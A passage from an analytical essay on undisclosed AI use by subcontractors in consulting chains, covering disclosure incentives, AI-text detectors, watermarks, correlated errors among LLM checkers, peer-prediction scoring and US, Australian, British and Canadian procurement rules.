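The freelancer also loses little unless somebody traces the AI use back to them. Suppose the ministry has a 20% chance of noticing it in the report, and each party in between has a 50% chance of tracing it to the next party down. If the freelancer works directly for the ministry, q is 20% and they should disclose. With one firm in between, q falls to 10% and the freelancer is better off staying silent. In the actual chain, which includes both the consultancy and the research firm, q is 5% and silence costs the freelancer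 only 40 on average. The consultancy bears most of the risk, even though the freelancer has the information, because it has to answer for the AI text if the ministry notices it and nobody can say where it came from.

### Why a middle party may prefer not to ask

The research firm could ask the freelancer whether they used AI. Judging by the interviews, many freelancers would answer honestly. But the firm might not welcome a yes, because it would then have to tell the consultancy, knowingly keep quiet, or pay somebody to redo the table.

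Suppose the firm would lose 100 by telling the consultancy about the AI use. If it said nothing and the AI use came out later, it would lose 800 if it had known and 300 if it had not, since people usually judge ignorance less harshly than deceit. With a 10% chance of exposure, a firm that doesn't ask the freelancer loses 30 on average, even if the freelancer did use AI. A firm that asks and hears yes loses 80 on average if it stays silent and 100 if it discloses. Asking therefore leaves the firm at least 50 worse off, unless the answer prompts it to check the table and it catches errors that would have cost more.

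People sometimes fail to ask about AI use out of trust rather than calculation, and their ignorance does not always reduce the loss. In Lacey v. State Farm, the lawyers who didn't ask had apparently just trusted a senior colleague, and their firm still had to share the cost.

Some middle parties go further and ask contractors to hide their AI use. Van Nuenen and colleagues interviewed a technical writer who worked for several clients in regulated industries. The writer said that all of them wanted the writer to use AI but also wanted text that detection software would not flag. These clients knew about the AI use and were worried that somebody else would find out.

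### Why silence does not give AI users away

According to a classic argument in economics, this sort of silence should not last. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who know the quality of their goods can end up disclosing it even when no law requires them to. If apple sellers can prove the grade of their apples at no cost, those with the best apples will do so because it earns them a higher price. Buyers then conclude that the silent sellers have worse apples and offer them less, which gives sellers of the second-best apples a reason to prove their grade too. This continues until only sellers of the worst apples stay silent, and buyers can infer the grade from their silence.

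By this argument, contractors who used no AI would prove it to get the higher price. Clients would then conclude that everyone else used AI, so an AI user would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

This fails because contractors who didn't use AI cannot easily prove it. Someone who did use AI can also write "I used no AI". A recording of the freelancer's screen would be better evidence, but it takes effort to make and watch, and it wouldn't show a chatbot on a second computer. Small signs of human work are easy to imitate. One of Van Nuenen and colleagues' interviewees edited AI-written reports and sometimes added a grammatical mistake so that coworkers would think a person had written them. Another, who wrote daily observations of small children for their parents, had given the AI old observations so that it could copy their style.

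The contractors who say nothing therefore still include both people who used AI and people who didn't. Suppose clients pay 1,000 for work they know was done without AI and 800 for work they know involved it, and that half of all contractors use AI. If no one says which they did, clients who know that half use AI will pay the average, 900. An AI user who discloses gets 800 instead of 900, which is the loss of 100 in the earlier example. A contractor who worked without AI gets 900 instead of 1,000 because the AI users don't disclose.

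The penalty changes as AI spreads. About 79% of Hwang and colleagues' freelancers used AI. If clients knew this and applied that rate to every freelancer, silent work would fetch about 842, and disclosure would cost only 42. With L still at 800, silence would then pay only while q was below about 5%. People who had worked without AI would lose 158 instead of 100, and they still could not prove that they had not used it. Real clients may not adjust this way. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

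A chain of contractors weakens the argument further. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers know that the seller is informed, so they can draw a conclusion from silence. When the research firm says nothing about AI, the consultancy cannot tell whether the firm is hiding AI use, has checked and found none, or never asked the freelancer.

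## How checking weakens along the chain and what can still detect AI work

If a client can't infer anything from a contractor's silence about AI, it has to rely on its instructions and on checks of the finished work. Both tend to weaken as the chain gets longer.

### How much of an instruction survives

Economists have studied this loss inside firms, where orders pass down through layers of managers. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that a subordinate carries out only a fraction a of what a superior intends. If every link loses the same share, the fraction that survives n links is

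aⁿ.

With a = 0.9, the ministry's four links preserve about 66% (0.9⁴) of what it wanted. Williamson used the model to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, a picture of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing. Such losses can occur even if everyone does their honest best, though Williamson expected larger losses where subordinates had aims of their own.

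The model assumes that nobody repairs a loss, which is too pessimistic for many instructions. If the ministry wants one row per study and the freelancer leaves out ten studies, the research firm can count the rows and send the table back. But a table made with a forbidden chatbot looks like any other table, so nobody knows there is anything to repair. Williamson's assumption therefore fits rules about working methods better than rules about deliverables.

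Nobody has measured how much of the intent behind a ban on AI each link preserves, and the share may differ from link to link. If three links each preserve 95% of the ministry's intent and the fourth preserves 60%, about 51% survives, and most of the loss occurs at the fourth link.

### When delegation loses nothing

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, showed that under certain conditions a principal who contracts only with a prime contractor, who then contracts with the suppliers, does as well as one who contracts with every supplier directly. The result compares the chain with the best direct contracts the principal could write when suppliers know their own costs better than it does.

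Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, explains that a prime contractor usually passes on less work than the principal would like, because it earns more on work it does itself. It also knows what the subcontractor charges, which the principal does not, and can add its own markup.

The principal can correct the first distortion if it observes either how much of the work the prime contractor did or what the prime contractor paid for the rest. It can then subsidise outsourcing until the prime contractor passes on the right amount. To deal with the markup, the principal must sign the contract before the prime contractor talks to the subcontractor. Neither knows the subcontractor's price at that point, so the principal can charge the prime contractor in advance for the profit the prime contractor expects to make from learning it. This works only if the prime contractor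 doesn't mind risk and can bear a loss when the price turns out to be high. Mookherjee reports that the same conditions are enough for longer chains if the layers match the divisions in the production process.

Hidden AI use breaks the condition that the principal can observe who did how much of the work, or at what cost. The freelancer at the bottom of the ministry's chain acts as a prime contractor, with the chatbot as supplier. The research firm can't see how many of the eighty rows the freelancer filled in by reading, or what the chatbot cost, so it can't adjust the fee for either. The assumed order of contracting may also fail, because a freelancer who tried the chatbot on a few studies before quoting a price already knew how cheap the job would be.

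Even where the conditions hold, the arrangement is vulnerable to collusion. Mookherjee points out that the prime contractor has a reason to exaggerate the cost of outsourcing because the principal subsidises it. The research firm and the freelancer could report two weeks of reading when it took an afternoon, and share the extra money.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose an editor at the research firm and an analyst at the consultancy both check the chapter on earlier research, and each misses 20% of its errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is

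p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. For two checkers who each miss 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16r. At r = 0.4 they both miss 10.4% of the errors. At r = 1 they miss exactly the same ones, 20% in all, and the second check achieves nothing.

If the editor and the analyst both paste the chapter into the same chatbot and ask it to find mistakes, r is likely to be high, because both checks rely on the same training and have the same gaps. A chatbot that took a figure from the wrong column when filling in a row may well accept that figure when checking the row. If nobody discloses the AI use, the consultancy will believe that two people have read the chapter and may expect about 4% of the errors to remain.

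*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a benchmark with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. Two of Meta's closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. A better checker can therefore raise r, but may still be worth using. If each checker missed 10% of the errors and r rose to 0.6, both would miss 6.4%, fewer than in the example with r = 0.4.

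Checking one company's model with another's helps little. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each model's accuracy mattered more than which company had made it.

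Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

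When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent. The exact figures may not apply to newer models or to checking a chapter, which is a broader task than judging pairs of sentences, as the models did in the study.

The pattern also appears in legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, so the difficulty lay in identifying which model was right.

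A model's confidence may not help identify errors that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, but there were only a dozen such answers and the overlap was not statistically significant.

A client can detect some of the errors that two AI checkers share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim together with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the client can't distinguish them from two checkers that are right. In the paper's example, two checkers wrongly accept the same ten false claims out of 100. They also accept the opposite of six of these,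 so the test exposes six errors and misses four.

### How many citations to check

Opening the original source avoids shared errors, because it doesn't rely on any model's reading of it. This takes time, so a client will usually check only a sample.

In Lacey v. State Farm, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were bad. If someone had picked three of the 27 at random, the chance of missing every bad one would have been

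18/27 × 17/26 × 16/25 ≈ 0.28.

Checking three citations would therefore have found a bad one 72% of the time, and checking five would have found one 89% of the time. Finding one should give the reader enough reason to check the rest.

Sampling works much less well when errors are rare. If only two of the 27 citations are bad, checking three has a 21% chance of finding at least one, and checking five has a 34% chance. A 90% chance requires checking 19, only eight fewer than the full list.

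These figures assume that the person checking recognises a bad citation. If they miss 20% of the bad ones they look at, the chance that three checks catch at least one of nine bad citations falls from 72% to about 62%. Someone who only did a quick catalogue search would miss far more. Manrique and colleagues used a model to grade 5,140 citations of legal rules by the 15 models, and tested its verdicts against a legal team's. Only 1.6% of the citations were to rules that did not exist, while 45.2% were to real rules that did not support the claim. Finding the second kind of error requires reading the source.

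Checking a row of the ministry's table means opening a study and finding its main result. If eight of the eighty rows are wrong, checking ten will find at least one of the errors about 67% of the time.

### What AI-text detectors can find

Software that detects AI writing looks for traces of a model in the text, whether or not the text is correct. It has become very good at recognising text that a model wrote from start to finish. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news and academic writing. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model from Google, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the study found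 that general-purpose models matched Pangram. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Detection at that price could make a freelancer who pastes in raw chatbot text more likely to be caught.

It takes little effort to make AI text harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research group, gave three models samples of an author's work, asked them to write in the same style, and ran the results through three detectors as available in June 2026. All three detectors had caught nearly everything the models wrote from a plain request, but they missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. A freelancer who has written reports before can easily supply such samples.

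Mixed work is harder still, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a model has rewritten or polished, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. By that standard, the best general-purpose models recognised the AI prose in 77% to 81% of cases. Pangram doesn't report very light edits as AI-assisted, so the study did not score it on these texts.

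*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) shows that a detector's accuracy depends heavily on how prohibited AI use is defined. When a model lightly edited research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 64% and 38% of the results. Neither flagged any of the originals. Pangram therefore missed 36% of the violations if the client bans AI altogether, but wrongly accused 64% of the writers if the client allows help with grammar. After another round of rewriting to make AI text seem human, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites.

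A worker can also write up a chatbot's ideas in their own words. Desai and colleagues asked the models separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. In such cases, the leading closed models correctly identified the origin of the ideas between 30% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. A ministry that pays for analysis would presumably care more about where the ideas came from than about who wrote the prose.

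A client also has to decide how many false accusations it will accept. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose setting this limit before choosing a detector. With a limit of 0.5%, a research firm that receives 200 chapters written by people should expect to accuse one writer wrongly. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, only Pangram met that limit without losing accuracy. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT, but false accusations rose when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use.

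The same study could not measure how much AI writing the detectors missed, because nobody knew which of the later applicants had used AI. A client has the same problem. It can test a detector on old reports to see how often it wrongly flags them as AI-written, but it has no collection of secretly AI-written reports to test how often the detector misses them.

In practice, people who pay for written work often rely on cruder signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who hire crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Of the 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 mentioned suspiciously fast answers or a style that resembled AI writing, and only five had used detection software. Nine had learned of the AI use from a worker. Researchers with more than five years'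 experience noticed AI use more often, which suggests that some of the others had missed it.

AI use is harder to detect in a chain because each firm reworks the text it receives. The research firm turns the freelancer's table into prose and the consultancy edits that prose, so the ministry's detector examines words that the freelancer never wrote. The ministry can't tell from a flagged chapter who used AI, and the table may have come from a chatbot even if the detector finds nothing.

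### Watermarks and drafting logs

Some methods try to record AI use as it happens. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's provider builds into the text, for example by making the model slightly favour certain words. Anyone who knows the pattern can test for it later. This requires the provider's cooperation, and a freelancer who runs an openly available model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Velutharambath and colleagues note that watermarks, like other detection methods, become much less reliable once somebody paraphrases the text. Research firms routinely paraphrase their sources, so the watermark could be lost before the text reaches the ministry, even if nobody is trying to hide it. Eighty rows of figures would leave little room for a watermark anyway, because the model can't swap one number for another as it can with words.

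A drafting log records what the writer typed, pasted and deleted, and when. It can expose the laziest cases, such as a chapter pasted in all at once. A writer can defeat it by retyping a chatbot's answer from another screen, and a log full of typing and corrections doesn't prove that anyone read the studies. Honest writers can also look suspicious if they draft in another program and paste in the result. Like the freelancer's note about AI, the log helps the ministry only if each party passes it up the chain.

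### Scoring workers against the chatbot

Labels and ratings have no style to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such work that doesn't require the client to know the right answers. It is a form of peer prediction, which scores workers by comparing their answers with other workers' answers to the same questions.

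Under ordinary peer prediction, if several workers copy from chatbots, they look reliable because their answers agree. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the client ask a chatbot the same questions and credit workers only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

The method takes two questions, q and q′, to which the client's chatbot gave the same answer, k. To score worker i, it picks a worker j who answered both questions and calculates

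T(i on q, j on q) − T(i on q, j on q′).

T is 1 if the two answers count as agreeing and 0 if they don't. For yes-or-no questions, agreeing usually just means giving the same answer. Where there are more options, the method learns from the data which answers go together. Answers h and l count as agreeing if

P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k) > 0.

This means that, among questions the chatbot answered with k, two workers give h and l to the same question more often than chance would predict. The worker's final score is an average over many pairs of questions, weighted by how often the chatbot gave each answer.

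In an invented example, workers label online comments as toxic or harmless, and careful readers consider half of the comments that a chatbot called toxic to be toxic. On these comments, a worker's score is how often their answer matches another worker's on the same comment, minus how often their answers match on different comments. Two careful readers agree on the same comment 80% of the time and match on different comments 50% of the time by chance, so each scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A worker who copies the chatbot labels all of these comments toxic, which matches a careful reader's answer half the time in both cases, so the copier scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two copiers always match in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

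The score therefore credits workers only for observations missing from the chatbot's output, which may be unfair to some honest workers whose own opinions happen to match it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real labels. In the first, five workers judged each of 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In the second, four people chose the answer they preferred in each of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. They then measured the chance that a genuine worker would score higher than a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average over many mixtures of cheaters and the value that the worst tenth of trials fell below.

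| Judgement | New score: average | New score: worst tenth | Best other method: average | Best other method: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Offensive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Toxic | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Preferred answer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

For the social media comments, the new score was only slightly better than the other methods on average. For the preferences, it was much better, and the other methods sometimes rated cheaters above genuine workers. The test was fairly easy for the new score because the client's chatbot and the one the cheaters copied from were both GPT-4. A client who doesn't know which model workers use can calculate the score with several models and take the lowest result. Some of the workers counted as genuine may also have cheated, which would make the figures somewhat inaccurate.

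The method is good at catching simple copying, where a worker answers each question either honestly or with a chatbot's answer (or a random one). Catching this requires only that, after the client accounts for its own chatbot's answers, two people's judgements have more in common than a person's and a chatbot's, or two chatbots'. This generally held in the tests when the client used the same model as the cheaters.

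Answers that blend a worker's own opinion with a chatbot's are harder to catch. For example, a worker might answer "toxic" if either the opinion or the chatbot's answer is "toxic". To rule out any gain from blending, the client's chatbot would have to account for nearly everything that the workers' chatbots have in common. It didn't in the tests, where two answers from the same model remained related even after allowing for a third. In a case constructed by Zhang and colleagues, two workers' own opinions match reliably when they are "harmless", and their chatbots' answers match reliably when they are "toxic". If both workers answer "harmless" only when their opinion and their chatbot's answer are both "harmless", they score higher than they would by being honest.

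Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies unrealistic for crowdworkers, since someone who has already formed an opinion gains little by cheating. But the freelancer in the ministry's chain did something similar, starting from the chatbot's output and correcting what looked wrong. Many people probably work this way without intending to deceive anyone, and the score cannot reliably distinguish them from people who read everything.

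The method also needs at least two people to answer the same questions. The research firm hired only one freelancer, so it would have to pay a second to redo part of the table. The firm would then be comparing facts about studies rather than opinions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their score may reward the wrong kind of agreement on tasks where models do better than people.

### Whether only the result matters

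A client might argue that it ordered a correct table and doesn't need to know how the freelancer made it. This is a good argument when the result is easy to check. For example, a mathematician can write a proof in a language that a proof-checking program can read, and the program then verifies every step. The client still has to make sure that the theorem is the one it asked for, but it doesn't need to know whether a person or a model found the proof, because banning AI would not make the result more reliable.

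The argument is weaker for the ministry's report. If the freelancer put unpublished studies into a chatbot, confidential material has left the chain, even if the table has no errors.

Suppose instead that the ministry wants independent opinions, and orders the same review from two consultancies to see whether they agree. If both reviews rest on one chatbot's reading of the eighty studies, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the ministry thinks, for the same reason that two checkers using one chatbot miss the same errors. In survey research and crowdsourcing, the client may be paying for people's own judgements. Some researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues worried that AI answers are too alike and reflect fewer human points of view. Checking the answers for correctness would not reveal this loss of variety.

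Undisclosed AI use can also lead to overcharging, depending on the contract. A freelancer who bills for two weeks of reading but spends an afternoon with a chatbot has overcharged, even if the table is good. If the fee is fixed, the bill may be fine, but the research firm will keep paying for two weeks' work because it doesn't know that the job has become cheaper.

Much of the work that clients delegate is hard to verify, and they learn little from a quick look at the result. Manrique and colleagues scored 11,055 written answers by AI models for relevance to the question and for correctness. Nearly all the answers were on topic, but relevance and correctness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08).

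If checking a row of the ministry's table against the original study takes half an hour, checking all eighty rows takes forty hours, half of the two weeks a careful reader might have needed to make the table. If the ministry knew that the chatbot had filled in twenty of the rows and that nobody had opened those studies, it could check just those rows in ten hours.

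## What procurement rules and liability law require when work is subcontracted

The ministry could try to get this information by contract, requiring the consultancy to disclose all AI use and to bind the research firm and the freelancer to the same duty through a flow-down clause. Public buyers have begun to write terms on AI, though few go that far. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through, produced three versions of one AI clause in 2026, and each revision required contractors to disclose less.

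### The March draft

GSA's March 2026 draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* would have required a contractor to "disclose all AI systems used in performance of this contract" to the contracting officer within 30 days of the award. The contractor would also have had to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI service provider. The draft defined a service provider as any entity outside the contract that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system", and it made the contractor responsible for that provider's compliance.

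Suppose the ministry were an American agency and its contract contained this draft. The consultancy would have to disclose the freelancer's chatbot, because it would be an AI system used in performing the contract. The freelancer would have no such duty, because someone who only uses a chatbot is probably not a service provider, and the draft did not tell contractors to repeat the disclosure term in their subcontracts. The consultancy would therefore have to disclose something that only the freelancer knew. If it were careless, it would list only its own software. To find out about the chatbot, it could put a matching term in its contract with the research firm and require the firm to do the same with its freelancers.

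Even if the contracting officer were told about the chatbot, they would learn its name but not which rows it had filled in. The deadlines also worked better for a company that sells AI systems than for a freelancer. The research firm might not hire anyone until months after the award, and the freelancer's job was supposed to take two weeks, less than the notice period for a new provider.

The ministry's contract might not have included the clause. Contracting officers were to insert it in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", and the ministry had ordered a report about buses rather than an AI system. On a narrow reading, the clause covered only AI the contractor supplied, so a consultant would have had to disclose AI only when selling it. *AI for GSA Contractors*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, interpreted the clause more broadly, as also covering AI the contractor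 used in its work.

One part of the draft addressed a situation similar to model swapping. It would have required AI systems to keep a summary of their intermediate steps, including "model routing decisions", meaning which model handled a request and why. A provider that rerouted requests when its main model was overloaded would have had to record this. A dishonest reseller could presumably have falsified the record.

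### The June draft

Companies objected strongly to the March version, and GSA published a new one on 17 June. Its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August.

The new draft covered only language models that process government data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. It also exempted models whose function was incidental to the main purpose of the purchase.

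The freelancer's use of a chatbot could still have triggered the clause. It counted anything a model produced under the contract as government data, so the table would probably have qualified even if all eighty studies were public. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) warned contractors about a nearly identical situation, in which a firm uses an outside language model internally to prepare work for a contract unrelated to AI.

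The consultancy could reasonably have replied that filling in a table is incidental to a report on buses and jobs. It would have been unclear whether this was right because the draft did not define the phrase, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out. If the freelancer had used an assistant built into a word processor, the other exemption might have applied, even if the same model had produced the same table.

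The prime contractor had to pass terms on to suppliers in four roles, each with its own flow-down clause:

- The developer designs or trains the model, or makes it available.
- The system operator hosts it and keeps it running.
- The system integrator chooses and configures it for a particular use.
- The service provider delivers the finished application to the people who use it.

The freelancer fits none of these roles, since using a chatbot is neither building nor supplying one. The company behind the chatbot could fit several. To comply, the consultancy would have had to get that company to accept terms for the freelancer's account, though the freelancer was two contracts further down and a stranger to the consultancy. Pullin and colleagues note that such a provider may not know that it is supporting a federal contract.

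The March duty to list every AI system had apparently been dropped. According to Pullin and colleagues, contractors had to report within 30 days of the award only if they had adapted a model to rules other than the federal government's. They also had to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model or a provider. The prime contractor had to use due diligence in choosing and overseeing its AI suppliers, and could show compliance either by passing on the terms to them or by collecting attestations (signed statements) from them.

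Letson and colleagues add that the prime contractor had 72 hours to report any known breach by a supplier. A consultancy that never asked about chatbots would have known of no breach to report. The duty of due diligence would have made not asking harder to defend, but it applied to the suppliers of the model, and a consultancy could easily have overlooked a freelancer hired to read.

### What came into force

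After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its purchasing regulations that let it act before making a formal rule. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and that there is no date yet for formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments.

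The final clause contains no general duty to disclose AI use. It applies when the government buys AI, but not to AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the government receives or has access to the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise. An October alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes the clause as "self-deleting" when it does not apply, meaning that it may remain in the contract but has no effect. The ministry ordered a report, so the freelancer's use of a chatbot would not trigger the clause, and nobody further up the chain would hear of it. A ministry that wanted to know would have to add its own disclosure term to the contract.

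The final clause requires much more if the ministry buys a chatbot for jobseekers and the consultancy hires another firm to set it up. The consultancy must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model where it handles government data. It must use best efforts to vet them and report material violations within 72 hours. It must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially worsens the model's performance or the truthfulness of its answers. A supplier that quietly switched the chatbot to a weaker model would probably breach this duty.

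GSA's stated purpose was to safeguard data, so the clause understandably has little to do with who wrote a report. But a freelancer who pastes the ministry's unpublished studies into a personal chatbot account can also leak data to an outside company, just as a careless AI supplier can. In a comment that Will quotes, the chip company Nvidia told GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia was arguing about AI suppliers, but its principle, taken literally, would also cover the freelancer. The final clause instead leaves the freelancer's handling of the data to whatever confidentiality terms the ministry's contract already contains.

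### What companies objected to

Many objections concerned terms that suppliers could not realistically pass on. BSA, a software industry association, argued that companies offering language model services probably could not comply without building custom systems for the government. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such developers publish a trained model for anyone to download and usually have no contract with the people who run it. If the freelancer ran such a model on a laptop, the consultancy would have nobody to sign its flow-down clause.

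GSA conceded part of this. Contractors no longer have to pass on the terms about foreign control when they use a fully open model, one whose weights, training data and code are all public. According to Will, models with only their weights published do not get this exception.

PSC also asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden. GSA's final version caps what a contractor can owe for decommissioning an AI system at 25% of the affected order, and extends the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data.

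The cost argument is convincing against a duty to negotiate with every company behind a model, but much weaker against a duty to disclose the use of a chatbot. The freelancer might need ten minutes to write a note listing the twenty rows that a chatbot filled in. The main cost to the freelancer is the lower fee that may follow, which the ministry would be unlikely to accept as a reason not to be told.

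Companies also worried about trade secrets. The March draft already let contractors provide documentation under confidentiality protections. In response to the concern, the June draft added that they need not hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets. Naming a chatbot reveals no code, but a consultancy may not want competitors to know which supplier it uses or how it gets reliable tables from a model, especially if the method took a year to work out. Disclosing these details to the contracting officer in confidence would keep them from competitors, but the client could still decide that the work should now be cheaper.

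Some contractors see a double standard in AI disclosure. David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, argues in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that GSA proposed costly disclosure rules for them without requiring itself to disclose its own use of generative AI. Civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses and label the "high-impact" ones, which require extra safeguards. Timm counted more than 50 uses listed in 2026 that involved procurement or administration, and agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. According to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026), as of October no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids.

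The Department of Veterans Affairs did not label its chat tool high-impact because its leaders compared it to a search engine, a comparison the department's inspector general called flawed. Freelancers who don't disclose their AI use reason similarly when they compare AI to an email program. Timm's complaint is fair, but a client that hides its own AI use still needs to know how its contractor produced a table. The double standard probably makes contractors less willing to believe that honesty will be rewarded.

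However, mentioning AI in a bid can help a contractor win. Timm describes a contract that NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, awarded to a company whose offer cost 15% more, partly because the company planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. A competitor protested that the selection criteria had not mentioned AI, but GAO, which also rules on such protests, found that the use of AI was sufficiently connected to the criteria. A contractor might therefore advertise AI to make its offer look modern, but not disclose it when that would reveal that it was paid for two weeks of reading that took an afternoon.

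### What Australia, Britain and Canada ask

Australia comes closest to a rule for the ministry's situation. Its Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for services in which the seller uses AI. The clauses require the seller to tell the buyer about planned AI use and get the buyer's approval, and the seller remains responsible for the work. They are templates, so they bind a consultant only if the buyer puts them into the contract.

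Such a clause would have covered the AI use that Deloitte did not mention to its client, as well as the use it had proposed, and given the department a clearer claim for breach of contract. It would not have uncovered the undisclosed use, because Deloitte's staff had already broken an internal policy of telling clients. In November 2025, the month after Deloitte's apology, the Australian government promised in its plan for AI in the public service to set clearer expectations of how outside providers use AI, but these will have little force until they are written into contracts.

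Britain relies on questions to bidders. A procurement policy note of February 2025, PPN 017, offers departments sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its bid and whether it will use AI to deliver the service. The answers do not affect the score, which should make it easier for bidders to be honest. But the consultancy would answer before it had hired the research firm, let alone the freelancer, so it could truthfully say that it had no plans to use AI. The ministry would have to ask again on delivery, and the consultancy would have to ask the research firm the same question.

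Canada's main federal rule on government AI, the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department that buys such a system must keep the right to access and test it. The directive does not cover a consultant who drafts a staffing plan with a chatbot, because the chatbot is not used to make administrative decisions about people. It also does not bind provinces, so it did not apply when Newfoundland and Labrador bought the plan with the false citations from Deloitte.

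The British and Canadian rules are older than the Deloitte reports. None of the three countries' rules gives the ministry a direct claim against the freelancer, and all of them depend on the prime contractor to find out whether the freelancer used AI.

### Who answers for a subcontractor

If nobody discloses the chatbot and the table turns out to be wrong, the ministry can seek compensation from the consultancy under ordinary contract law. The usual American rule is that a party that delegates its work remains liable for it unless the client agrees to release that party from liability. The consultancy promised a competent report, so it is responsible for a bad chapter even if it had never heard of the freelancer. The client can also forbid delegation, or insist on a particular person where it has a substantial interest in who does the work.

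Agency law can go further. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do what the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The subagent owes duties to both the principal and the appointing agent, including a duty to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to know, if they matter to the work.

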